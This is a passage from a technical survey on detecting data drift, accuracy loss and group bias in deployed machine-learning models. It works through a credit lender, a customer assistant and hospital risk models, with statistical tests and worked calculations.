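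The uncorrected counts are also suspiciously low. Fourteen independent tests at a 5% false alarm rate would raise at least one false alarm on 51% of days, or about 15 days in 30, but the appendix reports at most 0.4 for the KS test. The supposedly uncorrected runs may well have included a correction. The paper also gives the corrected threshold as 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036, and it reports no detection rates with the correction. A stricter threshold must reduce both true and false alarms, but this experiment doesn't show by how much. These problems don't affect the PSI results.

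### Detectors that follow the errors

Some detectors track the model's errors, case by case, rather than its inputs. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent errors and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the average error differs between the two parts by more than chance is likely to explain, ADWIN signals drift and drops the older part.

The Page-Hinkley test keeps a running sum of how far each case's error exceeds the average so far, minus a small allowance. It signals drift when the sum rises a set threshold above its lowest point. If a model's error rate goes from 10% to 20% and the allowance is 0.01, the sum grows by at most 0.09 per case on average, so reaching a threshold of 50 takes at least 550 cases.

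The default settings of these detectors can't be trusted on new data. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) tested several of them on 10,000 artificial streams that began with 2,500 drift-free cases. Page-Hinkley raised a false alarm in 99.6% of the streams and ADWIN in 0.9%. On different artificial data, *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) got 13% for Page-Hinkley and 18% for ADWIN, again with default settings. Part of the reason is probably that Page-Hinkley's threshold is in the same units as the error, so a threshold that suits right-or-wrong verdicts can be far too low for errors measured in euros.

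Error-stream detectors need labels, which makes them slow for the credit model, and they may miss drift altogether. Hinder and colleagues warn that the connection between a model's errors and real drift is vague and depends heavily on the type of model, so they advise against using errors to monitor for drift in general.

### Testing every week

A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, since 1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93. A stricter threshold only delays the problem. With a 0.1% false alarm rate, the chance is 5% over one year but 65% over twenty. Bonferroni's correction requires a fixed number of tests, but monitoring has no planned end. Farran points out that the drift detector ADWIN has the same weakness, because its guarantee covers one window and the number of windows keeps growing.

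*Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect in systems where a language model grades outputs, as the lender's judge does. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, repeatedly compares recent averages with earlier ones. It raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

Anytime-valid tests solve this by limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks the result. In the example of the five income bands, each new applicant is equally likely to be in any band if nothing has changed. The software starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 or 1.4 for each applicant, from the lowest band to the highest. These multipliers average 1, so without drift the expected score stays at 1.

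Jean Ville published a theorem in 1939 showing that the probability of such a score ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If the lender sets the alarm at 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor. If the shares move to 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28%, the score typically grows by about 4% per applicant and reaches 20 after roughly 75 applicants.

Those multipliers suit one shift, and they would shrink the score if applicants became poorer instead. Practical methods learn the multipliers from incoming data. Kuang and Xia (2026) do this in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* by ranking each new case within a fixed reference sample. Many earlier methods added new cases to the reference, so after a change the drifted cases soon made up much of it and later ones no longer looked unusual. Reusing a fixed sample makes the ranks depend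 on each other, and Kuang and Xia derive an exact formula for that dependence. In nine simulated settings, their main test needed 10% to 23% fewer cases than its closest competitor to reach an 80% detection rate.

Even so, such a test detects only the kind of change it is designed for. One version of Kuang and Xia's test checks whether values have become higher or lower. It missed nearly all cases in which the values had spread out equally in both directions. A second version, designed for changes in spread, caught nearly all of them.

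The size of the reference sample also limits the chance of detecting a change, because more new data can't make up for knowing too little about the old data. If a bell-shaped variable moves by 0.2 standard deviations and the reference has 100 cases, their formula gives at most a 64% chance of detection. This maximum applies to any test with a 5% limit that makes no assumptions about the distribution, however long the monitoring lasts. With thousands of past applications, the maximum is practically 100%, so this is mainly a problem for new products.

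The guarantee delays detection less than one might expect. In Farran's simulations, an anytime-valid monitor raised false alarms in 3.8% of the streams and took 77 cases on average to detect an abrupt change. ADWIN took 27 and also raised fewer false alarms, but it isn't guaranteed to do so on other streams or over longer periods.

The guarantee limits alarms only when the population stays exactly the same, and a lender's applicants always change at least slightly. With 2,000 new cases every week, even a trivial change will probably set off the alarm eventually. The lender can reduce such alarms by also requiring a minimum shift, such as an overlap below 95%. The limit also applies only up to the first alarm. If the lender restarts the monitor each time with the full 5%, false alarms can accumulate, so each new run needs a smaller share of the total.

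### Telling covariate drift from concept drift

Retraining is the obvious response to concept drift, because the relation the model learned between inputs and outcomes no longer holds. After pure covariate drift, that relation still holds, so retraining may waste labels. Input tests can't distinguish the two kinds of drift because they don't use outcomes. Error-stream detectors can't either, because errors also rise when more applicants come from a group that the model has always scored inaccurately.

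Oda's method uses two old-versus-new classifiers. For the lender, both would try to tell whether a loan came from last year or this year. One gets only the application, and the other also gets the outcome. If only the mix of applicants has changed, the outcome adds nothing once the application is known, and the two classifiers do equally well. If similar applicants now default more often, a default is a clue that the loan is recent, and the classifier with the outcome does better. The measure of concept drift is

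D = CE(Z|X) − CE(Z|X,Y),

where Z is the year and CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a classifier predicts cases it was not trained on. A companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026), describes D as exactly the part of a difference between datasets that covariate drift cannot explain.

The method has a third result, "incomparable", for old and new inputs that barely overlap. If the lender moved from mortgages to student loans, there would be no similar applicants to compare, so nobody could tell whether such applicants still behave the same.

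Oda tested the method on 40 artificial streams: 20 with concept drift, 10 with pure covariate drift and 10 with no drift. The method detected every change, identified each type correctly and raised no false alarms. ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one of the two kinds of concept drift, and an input-only classifier missed all concept drift. But with only 40 streams, the method's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, and all the changes were artificial.

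The method is also slow, needing 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change. In Oda's comparison, a rival method called WATCH detected one kind of concept drift within 34 to 51 cases, but missed three of five changes of the other kind. When labels arrived 1,000 cases late, the method detected concept drift exactly 1,000 cases later. The lender approves about 62,000 loans in the year it waits for outcomes, so detecting a change a few hundred cases sooner or later would make no difference to the lender.

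Change would probably be harder to detect in credit data than in the benchmark too. If the same kinds of people apply and their default rate rises from 4% to 6%, D is only about 0.001. Oda measured values between 0.13 and 0.24 in a dataset of insect recordings with known changes. Because defaults are rare, even a 50% increase, which would hurt the lender badly, gives the classifier little evidence of the change.

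Oda then tested whether the diagnosis is worth having, by comparing policies for what to do after an alarm. Each retraining used 2,000 labels.

| Policy | Accuracy, first concept drift | Accuracy, second concept drift | Accuracy, covariate drift | Labels used on covariate drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.867 | 0.604 | 0.894 | 0 |
| Always retrain | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.896 | 2,000 |
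| Retrain only on concept drift | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0 |

Retraining helped a great deal after concept drift, but after covariate drift it used 2,000 labels to gain only 0.002. The paper suggests that unnecessary retraining can do harm, though it did not in this experiment.

The result also depends on whether the model was right for every kind of input before the drift. A real credit model trained on very few people under 25 may score them badly. If many more of them start to apply, the change is covariate drift, and retraining with their data could help considerably.

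Quick alarms don't guarantee a better model either. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) found a significant correlation between the number of correct alarms and the model's error in 14 of 29 configurations. In 12 of those 14, more correct alarms went with higher error. The paper treats this as evidence that too many alarms can harm a model, which is plausible if each alarm triggers an update. But harder data could cause both the errors and the alarms, and the paper counted alarms as correct even if they came up to 200 cases before the drift.

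### Drift without worse outputs

The lender can't determine from any of the input tests whether its decisions got worse. For example, the credit model might correctly predict default risks of 8, 6, 4, 3 and 2% for the five income bands. If the bands' shares move from 20% each to 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28%, the average risk falls from 4.6% to 4.0%. If they move instead to 28, 24, 20, 16 and 12%, it rises to 5.2%. In both cases, PSI is 0.084 and every prediction is as accurate as before.

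Changes in different variables can also cancel out. In a simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, applicants had fewer recent credit enquiries but more credit cards with other providers. The PSI for the number of cards reached 0.20, enough for an investigation under Lewis's rule, but the average default risk fell only from 9.9% to 9.7%.

Some drift makes a model's outputs safer. *WATCH* (2025), the paper that introduced the rival method, describes a shift in medical spending data after which a model's prediction ranges contained the true value more often than before. A standard anytime-valid test still raised an alarm. Because the data had changed, this was not a false alarm, and no threshold for false alarms would have prevented it. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) argues for this reason that monitoring should target changes that affect the model rather than any change in the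 data.

The same alarm can also have either a harmless or a harmful cause. If PSI jumps for the number of recent credit enquiries, more applicants may be shopping around for a loan, and the model may score them as accurately as before. Or, in an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new competitor may have checked everybody's credit file for a marketing campaign. This adds one enquiry to each person's file, so the model overstates the risk of people whose circumstances haven't changed.

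Rabanser and colleagues suggest using the old-versus-new classifier to rank cases by how confidently it identifies them as new. People can then label the top-ranked cases and check the model on them. They call this a heuristic, and it shows how the model does on the most unusual cases, where it may do worse than average. For the assistant, an employee could read the 100 most unfamiliar conversations in about five hours and see whether the replies were wrong. Labels for the 100 most unfamiliar loan applications would take up to a year to arrive, and might never arrive.

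## Detecting loss of accuracy when outcomes arrive late

The lender needs repayment data to tell whether the credit model's decisions have got worse, but those data arrive up to a year late for approved loans and never for refused applicants.

### Labels that come late or never

Suppose, as before, that the default rate among approved borrowers rises from 4% to 6%, so that defaults among a week's loans rise from 48 to 72. After a full year of repayment data, one week's loans are almost enough to show the rise, since chance typically moves the count by only about 7. But during that year the lender approves another 62,000 loans at the higher default rate, which leads to about 1,250 more defaults than the old rate would have.

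The default rate among loans with a known outcome is too high at first, because the lender learns of a default when it happens but can confirm full repayment only at the end of the loan. If 20 of a week's borrowers have defaulted six months after approval and nobody has finished repaying, that rate is 100%. The lender should instead compare loans of the same age.

Comparing loans of the same age can also provide an earlier signal. Suppose half of the borrowers who default have missed a payment by month three, and hardly anyone else has. At that age, four weeks of loans would normally include about 96 borrowers with a missed payment, but 144 after the rise, so the lender could detect the change in about four months. A missed payment is a surrogate label here, an early outcome used in place of the real one. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring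 Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give the example of using hospital readmission within 30 days in place of 90-day outcomes, and warn that surrogates can become less reliable over time. If the lender starts offering payment holidays, early missed payments will fall even if defaults don't.

Waiting doesn't reveal whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a paper on trading decisions, calls this the selective-labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for the cases a rule accepts, so any evaluation of the rule based on them is biased. If the lender had approved all 2,000 of a week's applicants, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2.4%, if every refused applicant had repaid, to 42.4%, if none had. Repayment data from the approved applicants alone can't narrow that range.

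In real lending data the gap can be much larger. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the American lending platform LendingClub, covering 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted, and 337,277 rejected applications. The outcome is therefore missing for 86% of applicants. The inputs for approved and rejected applicants aren't fully comparable either, because the credit department may have reduced the amount recorded for an approved loan, while the amount recorded for a rejected application is what the person asked for.

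Credit analysts try to fill the gap with reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) does this with a simple regression model that labels only the refused applicants with the highest and lowest predicted risks. Refused applicants differ from accepted ones, and a regression can extrapolate beyond the accepted group, unlike methods based on decision trees. The new labels may improve the training data, but they are predictions, so they aren't evidence that the credit model is accurate. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* cites tests from 2004 in which the assumption behind reject inference held only under narrow conditions.

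A direct method is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the lender would otherwise refuse. At 20 a week, it would make 1,040 such loans in a year. If 15% of them defaulted, the lender would have 156 defaults and could estimate the default rate among these applicants to within about two percentage points. It would need legal advice first, because it would be lending to people it expects to have trouble repaying.

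### A test on the running error

When labels do arrive, the lender needs a rule for deciding when the error has grown too large. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, start from a test that Podkopaev and Ramdas published in 2022. Let R₀ be the accepted error rate, measured before release, and let Rₜ be the error rate in period t. The running risk is the average so far:

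R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t.

The monitor should raise an alarm when the running risk R̄ₜ exceeds the accepted rate R₀ by more than the tolerance ε. Since both rates are estimates, the monitor calculates a lower bound Lₜ for the running risk and an upper bound U₀ for the accepted rate, and raises the alarm when Lₜ > U₀ + ε. The lower bound is anytime-valid, so the lender can check it every week without adding false alarms.

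This test ignores harmless drift, but it reacts slowly because it averages over the model's whole life. Suppose the default rate is 4% for a year and then rises to 6%, and the test tolerates an increase of one point. The running average passes 5% only after a full year at the higher rate, even if every label arrives immediately. Zhang and colleagues chose the running average to detect persistent decline, and they note that other methods test the error at each moment. The lender could restart the average every quarter if it divides the permitted false alarm rate among the restarts.

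### Combining a few labels with many predictions

Labels for the customer assistant are costly rather than late, because an employee can judge a conversation in about three minutes. Zhang and colleagues' method, prediction-powered risk monitoring, uses a second model to make such labels go further. In the lender's case, employees would check a random sample of conversations and a judge model would read all of them. The estimated error rate is

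R̂ = η × M + (H − η × M′),

where M is the share of unchecked conversations in which the judge finds a problem, M′ is the judge's share for the checked sample, H is the employees' share for that sample, and η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

If the judge flags problems in 3.0% of the unchecked conversations and 3.1% of the 1,000 checked ones, and employees find problems in 1.9% of those same 1,000, then with η = 1 the estimate is 3.0 + (1.9 − 3.1), or 1.8%. A judge that flags too much doesn't bias the result, because the excess appears in both M and M′ and cancels out on average, so the lender doesn't need to measure the judge's detection rate and specificity separately.

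The estimate's precision depends heavily on η. With the judge from the earlier example, which had 80% detection and 98.5% specificity, setting η to 1 makes the estimate hardly more precise than the employees' labels alone, because false flags add about as much noise as correct flags remove. With η near 0.5, the 1,000 checked conversations give about the same precision as 1,600 would without a judge. Zhang and colleagues set η from past data only, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

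Both tests gave the method one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In the first, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and its error passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and a monitor using only labels at about step 800. A monitor without labels never raised one. In the second test, a language model got harder questions from step 200, and its error passed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. When GPT-4.1, a better model, served as the second model, the average alarm came earlier, at step 450.

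The method shortened the detection delay after the limit was passed by 12% to 20%, or by about a third with GPT-4.1. This is a useful improvement, but the experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen all of these delays.

The credit model can't benefit in the same way. The method needs some fresh labels in every period, drawn at random from the same population as the unlabelled cases. The lender's repayment labels are a year old and cover only the applicants it approved.

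### Estimating accuracy from confidence

*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) sorts methods for estimating accuracy without new labels into four groups: those that use a second task with known answers, a learned relation between data changes and accuracy, agreement between models, or the model's confidence. The confidence-based methods are the easiest to add to an existing system because they need only the model's outputs.

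The simplest of these methods uses a classifier's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy, so an average confidence of 90% gives an estimated accuracy of 90%. Another starts from the accuracy measured on old labelled data and subtracts any fall in average confidence since then. A third uses the old data to set a confidence threshold, chosen so that the share of cases above it equals the measured accuracy. If accuracy was 90%, then 90% of the old cases lie above the threshold. The share of new cases above the same threshold is the estimate of current accuracy.

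For the credit model, the lender can add up the predicted default risks to estimate how many loans will default. If 1,200 approved loans have an average predicted risk of 4%, it expects 48 defaults. If riskier people apply and the average rises to 5.2%, it expects about 62. This works as long as the model is calibrated, meaning that about 5 of every 100 loans with a predicted risk of 5% do default. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), models calibrated on old data often give unreliable confidence scores after covariate drift. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) corrects the scores separately for each class of outcome, and gets its most accurate estimates by combining several confidence scores. Separate corrections should matter for a lender, because defaults are rare and an average over all loans mostly reflects the people who repay.

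Such corrections don't help if the applications look the same but the applicants have become less able to repay, perhaps because rents have gone up. The model still predicts a 4% default rate, so the estimate stays at 48 defaults. If the true rate has risen to 6%, there will be 72.

No label-free method can tell from the data alone that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed if the distribution of inputs stays the same. For example, two economies could have identical applicants, P(X), but different default risks for those applicants, P(Y|X). A monitor without labels gets the same data in both, so it must raise alarms equally often in both. Its detection rate for a change in P(Y|X) alone therefore equals its false alarm rate. It can do better only with an added assumption about how outcomes relate to inputs.

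### Disagreement between models

Models that fit the same training data equally well can still disagree about unfamiliar cases. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that uses such disagreement as a warning.

1. Engineers train a neural network whose last layer holds a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. Sampling from that range gives many slightly different models.
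2. Before release, the software draws repeated batches of old cases. For each batch, it measures how often each sampled model disagrees with the main one, and stores the highest rate.
3. After release, it calculates the same figure for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if the figure is higher than, say, 90% of the stored ones.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets in which accuracy was known to fall, with a permitted false alarm rate of 10%. The table compares D3M with Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement.

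| Data and change | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% |
| Newly collected photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% |

Detectron did better than D3M on two of the three datasets with 50 cases, but it needs the original training data during monitoring and has to keep retraining models. D3M doesn't need retraining or the original data during monitoring, which is useful if privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping patient records on the machine that runs the model.

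The results on heart disease are too noisy to rely on. The average detection rate fell when the batch doubled from 10 to 20 cases. At 50 cases, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 points across ten training runs, so a hospital that trains the monitor once wouldn't know whether it had a good run.

Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later half-years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on groups with more and more patients of other ages, accuracy fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods detected the change.

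D3M's mathematical guarantees assume that the true relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If identical applicants start defaulting at 6% instead of 4%, the sampled models disagree no more than before, so D3M misses the change. It also fails, even with a larger batch, if the plausible models already disagree as much on old cases as on new ones.

### Following gradual change, and buying labels

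*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes IUPM, a method for carrying old labels forward when data changes gradually. IUPM matches each new case with similar cases from the previous period, matches those with cases from the period before, and continues back to the last labelled data. It then passes the old labels forward along this chain and compares them with the model's predictions. The matching uses optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance between the two periods' cases.

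Koebler and colleagues tested IUPM on a model that classifies American yearbook portraits as male or female. They trained the model on photographs from 1930 to 1934 and gave IUPM labels from 1935. The model's accuracy stayed almost constant until 1966, then dropped sharply and partly recovered by 1996. One likely reason is that men's hairstyles around 1980 resembled women's around 1930. IUPM was the only method that followed the drop, because hair grew longer gradually and the chain could follow the change from year to year.

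IUPM's advantage over confidence-based methods varies between tests. On handwritten digits rotated by 180° in 20 steps, its accuracy estimates were wrong by 10 percentage points on average, against 48 to 63 points for confidence-based methods. On ordinary photographs altered by blur, rotation and other changes, its average error was 5.4 points, against 6.6 for the best confidence-based method.

The estimate becomes less reliable with every step in the chain. Koebler and colleagues prove that its error is at most the sum of Lᵢεᵢ over all steps, where εᵢ is how far the inputs moved in step i and Lᵢ is a limit on how quickly outcomes can change with the inputs. IUPM also measures its uncertainty, which is high when a case's chain leads back to old cases with contradictory labels. When the uncertainty passes a set level, people label the most uncertain cases.

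Asking people for labels can greatly reduce the error. In one artificial test with rotating clusters of points, the average error fell from about 30 percentage points to 3. Across the artificial tests, people had to supply labels in 10 to 15 of 100 steps, compared with 19 to 35 when the software chose the cases in other ways. Each request covered half of the cases in that step, though, so a busy service would need a lot of labelling.

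IUPM assumes that similar cases in consecutive periods have similar outcomes. Strictly, this means two identical applicants one week apart must have the same default risk. If the same kinds of people apply each week but default more often, IUPM matches them with earlier applicants, copies the old labels and keeps estimating 4%. The lender can pay employees to read and label the assistant's conversations, but it can't get the outcome of a loan that still has ten months to run.

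### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Labels can mislead even if they are complete and arrive on time. Suppose a hospital's alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of those 40 from deteriorating. The alert's measured precision, the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome, falls from 40% to 20%, although the predictions are as good as before. If staff later ignore the alert, precision returns to 40%, and the dashboard shows an improvement even though patients are getting worse care.

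*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that ignoring such treatment can increase false alarms. Excluding treated patients doesn't solve this, because the remaining patients mostly have low predicted risks, and the mix changes as staff gain or lose trust in the model. The paper finds that monitoring can still be valid if it compares patients with the same characteristics and one of two conditions holds. Either the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how those patients would have done without treatment, or any such relation stays constant over time. The hospital can't confirm the first condition from its records, because nobody observes how a treated patient would have done untreated.

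Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu are more sceptical about estimating how many bad outcomes a model prevents. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) concludes that evaluations without data from an actual intervention either estimate nothing meaningful, need strong assumptions or give only a best case.

The distorted measurement can lead to patient harm if the model is retrained. A model retrained on the hospital's new records would predict a 20% risk of deterioration for patients like the 100. If the alert requires a predicted risk of 30%, it would stop flagging them, staff would stop treating them, and the number who deteriorate would return to 40 in 100. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites earlier work showing that naive updating of this kind can reduce a model's performance.

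In lending, acting on a prediction can instead make the model look more accurate than it is. If the lender charges risky borrowers more interest, the higher payments may cause some of the defaults that the model predicted. Withholding the action from a random sample of cases would reveal its effect. A hospital will hesitate to withhold a useful alert from one patient in ten, but a lender that phones risky borrowers before a payment is due could skip one call in ten at random and compare the results.

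### Declines measured in hospitals

The largest study here covers a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which patients will die or enter hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the model's original formula to 27.8 million yearly records of 7.2 million veterans, with scores from 2016 to 2020. They counted the highest-scoring 10% of patients as high-risk.

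| Measure | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died or entered hospital | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Precision among high-risk patients | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Share of all cases that the model flagged | 48% | 48% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |

Accuracy was a useless measure in this case because a model that flagged nobody would have scored above 96%. Precision fell by 22%, with about 18,000 more false positives in a year, almost entirely because there were fewer deaths and hospital stays during the pandemic. The outcome became about 21% rarer, while the model still found the same share of cases. Kolla and colleagues did find that the predicted risks had become inaccurate for the patients with the highest scores. They found no significant decline in any measure before the pandemic.

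Kolla and colleagues measured the decline afterwards, so their study doesn't show how quickly a live monitor would have detected it. A simple calculation suggests that detection could have been fast. With a 5% false alarm rate, about 540 flagged patients are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 18.3% to 14.3%. The agency's yearly high-risk group has more than 500,000 patients, so the main delay would have been the 90-day wait for outcomes.

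*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. It reports two measures of quality, AUROC and the calibration slope. AUROC is the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who doesn't. The calibration slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower if the model's high risk estimates are too high and its low ones too low. Each table cell gives the values before release, in the first six months after release, and later.

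| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Delay of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

Calibration worsened first. Over the first three months, the calibration slope dropped by an average of 0.08 and AUROC by only 0.01, so a team that watched only AUROC would have noticed much later. Missing inputs were associated with poorer calibration in all four systems, while changes in patient demographics had almost no relation to it. Software can count missing inputs without waiting for labels, and the lender could do the same with blank income fields.

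Kopanitsa interprets the falling slopes as a sign that the models got worse, but treatment could explain part of the pattern. If staff act on high scores and prevent some of the predicted outcomes, the high predicted risks will look exaggerated and the slope will fall. The two largest drops were in the deterioration and sepsis systems, which prompt staff to act through an escalation list or an alert. The diagnosis system, which has no such alert, changed much less. Four systems are too few to establish whether treatment explains the difference.

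Some models decline less. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest but statistically significant drop in AUROC when a model for predicting death after surgery was used live, even though its developers had trained it on a broader group of patients.

### Should valid tests be standard in digital health?

Dolin and colleagues argue that clinical AI needs routine monitoring with stated error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. In their view, the usual checks are manual, occasional and late, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline.

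One proposal is to test first for changes in the data and then for loss of performance. One performance test checks whether the model's performance has fallen by more than an agreed margin since release, and another checks whether it still meets a fixed minimum. A hospital needs both, because a model that starts at 95% accuracy can lose ten percentage points and still meet a minimum of 80%, while one that starts just above the minimum can drop below it without falling by more than the margin.

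The practical objection is that many hospitals couldn't run such tests. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* points out that many health systems lack the infrastructure and expertise, and that American and European regulators encourage monitoring without specifying methods. A hospital that flags only 20 patients a week would also need about six months to collect the 540 outcomes in the earlier calculation.

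Dolin and colleagues criticise a rival approach, conformal prediction, because it assumes that the order of the cases doesn't matter, which is doubtful when patients share wards, treatments and seasons. Their own tests make a stronger assumption, that cases within each period are independent and come from the same distribution. They also leave causal analysis to future work, so a test could meet its stated error rates and still flag a model as failing because treatment succeeded.

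These are good reasons to specify the tests more carefully, but they hardly justify continuing to rely on occasional manual checks. If a hospital writes down its margin, false alarm rate and method of counting treated patients, others can at least criticise its choices. However, it shouldn't automatically choose a 5% false alarm rate. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes an alternative view in which monitoring aims to minimise patients' exposure to a faulty model. If the small hospital accepts a 20% false alarm rate, it needs about 240 outcomes instead of 540 and can detect the same decline in about three months.

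## Detecting biased outputs after deployment

A model's average accuracy can hold steady while its results get worse for one group. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives the example of a credit model that passes a fairness audit at launch. Six months later the lender retrains it. Accuracy stays the same, but the gap in approval rates between groups grows past the limit that would have stopped the launch. No alarm goes off, because nobody has measured the gap since the audit. AIF360 and Fairlearn, two widely used toolkits for measuring fairness, each report on a single evaluation, so they don't solve this by themselves.

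A monitor therefore has to repeat the measurement for each group, over many decisions at a time.

### Three measures to compare across groups

| Measure | What it compares | Outcomes needed | When the lender can calculate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of applicants that the model approves | None | The same week |
| Error rates | Share of good borrowers that it refuses, and share of future defaulters that it approves | Repayment by approved and refused applicants | Never fully |
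| Calibration | Actual default rate among loans with the same predicted risk | Repayment by approved applicants | About a year later |

*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes two common standards based on error rates. Equal opportunity requires the same detection rate in every group, so good borrowers in each group must have the same chance of approval from the lender. Equalised odds also requires the same false alarm rate. Approving 20 otherwise refused applicants a week at random would help measure these rates, but a group that makes up a tenth of applicants would get only about 100 of these loans a year.

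These measures conflict when groups differ in how often they repay. Suppose the credit model sorts applicants into a low-risk band, where 90% would repay, and a high-risk band, where 50% would. These rates are the same for older and younger applicants, so the model is calibrated for each group. The lender approves all low-risk applicants and no others.

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
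|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80% | 70% |
| Approval rate | 75% | 50% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 84% | 64% |
| Approval rate among those who would default | 38% | 17% |

To give younger applicants who would repay the same 84% chance of approval, the lender would have to approve another 28 of every 100 younger applicants, all from the high-risk band. Fourteen of them would default, and the lender would still refuse older applicants with the same predicted risk. Calibration and equal error rates are compatible only if the groups repay equally often or the model predicts perfectly. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls choosing a measure a policy decision, which seems right, since no amount of data would settle it.

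The choice of fairness measure also affects which changes a monitor can detect. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) examines what happens when an outcome becomes more common in one group, while the people with each outcome look the same to the model as before. A fixed model's error rates then stay the same, but other fairness measures can drift. A monitor that tracks only error rates would miss this. If the share of younger loan applicants who would repay falls from 70% to 60%, for example, the model still approves 64% of those who would repay and 17% of those who would default. But its approval rate for younger applicants falls from 50% to 45%, and the default rate among those it approves rises from 10% to 15%.

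### One week of approvals

Suppose 1,800 of a week's applicants belong to the country's ethnic majority and 200 to a minority. The model approves 62% of the majority applicants and 54% of the minority applicants, a ratio of 0.54 / 0.62, or 0.87.

The lender passes the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The rule comes from US hiring guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, and it is losing official support. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' approach to unequal effects conflicts with employment law, and that the federal personnel office has removed references to the guidelines from its own rules. In lending, Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the US consumer finance regulator stopped recognising liability for unequal effects under the main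 credit discrimination law in July 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that federal housing law and some state laws still recognise it.

The four-fifths rule is a crude statistical test because it ignores sample size. For a group with 20 applicants a week, the ratio would fall below 0.80 in about one week in nine even if the model treated everyone alike. The result also depends on whether the ratio compares approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.98, well above the threshold, but the second group is refused twice as often.

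A significance test does take sample size into account. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,800 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 200) = 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points. The gap of 8 points is therefore about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large in about 3% of weeks. So a single week passes the four-fifths rule and fails an ordinary 5% significance test. It would be wrong to call either result decisive, and the lender's own limit, a gap of 5 points over a quarter, is better than both. Over 13 weeks the standard error shrinks to about 1 point, so a gap of 8 points would clearly exceed the limit.

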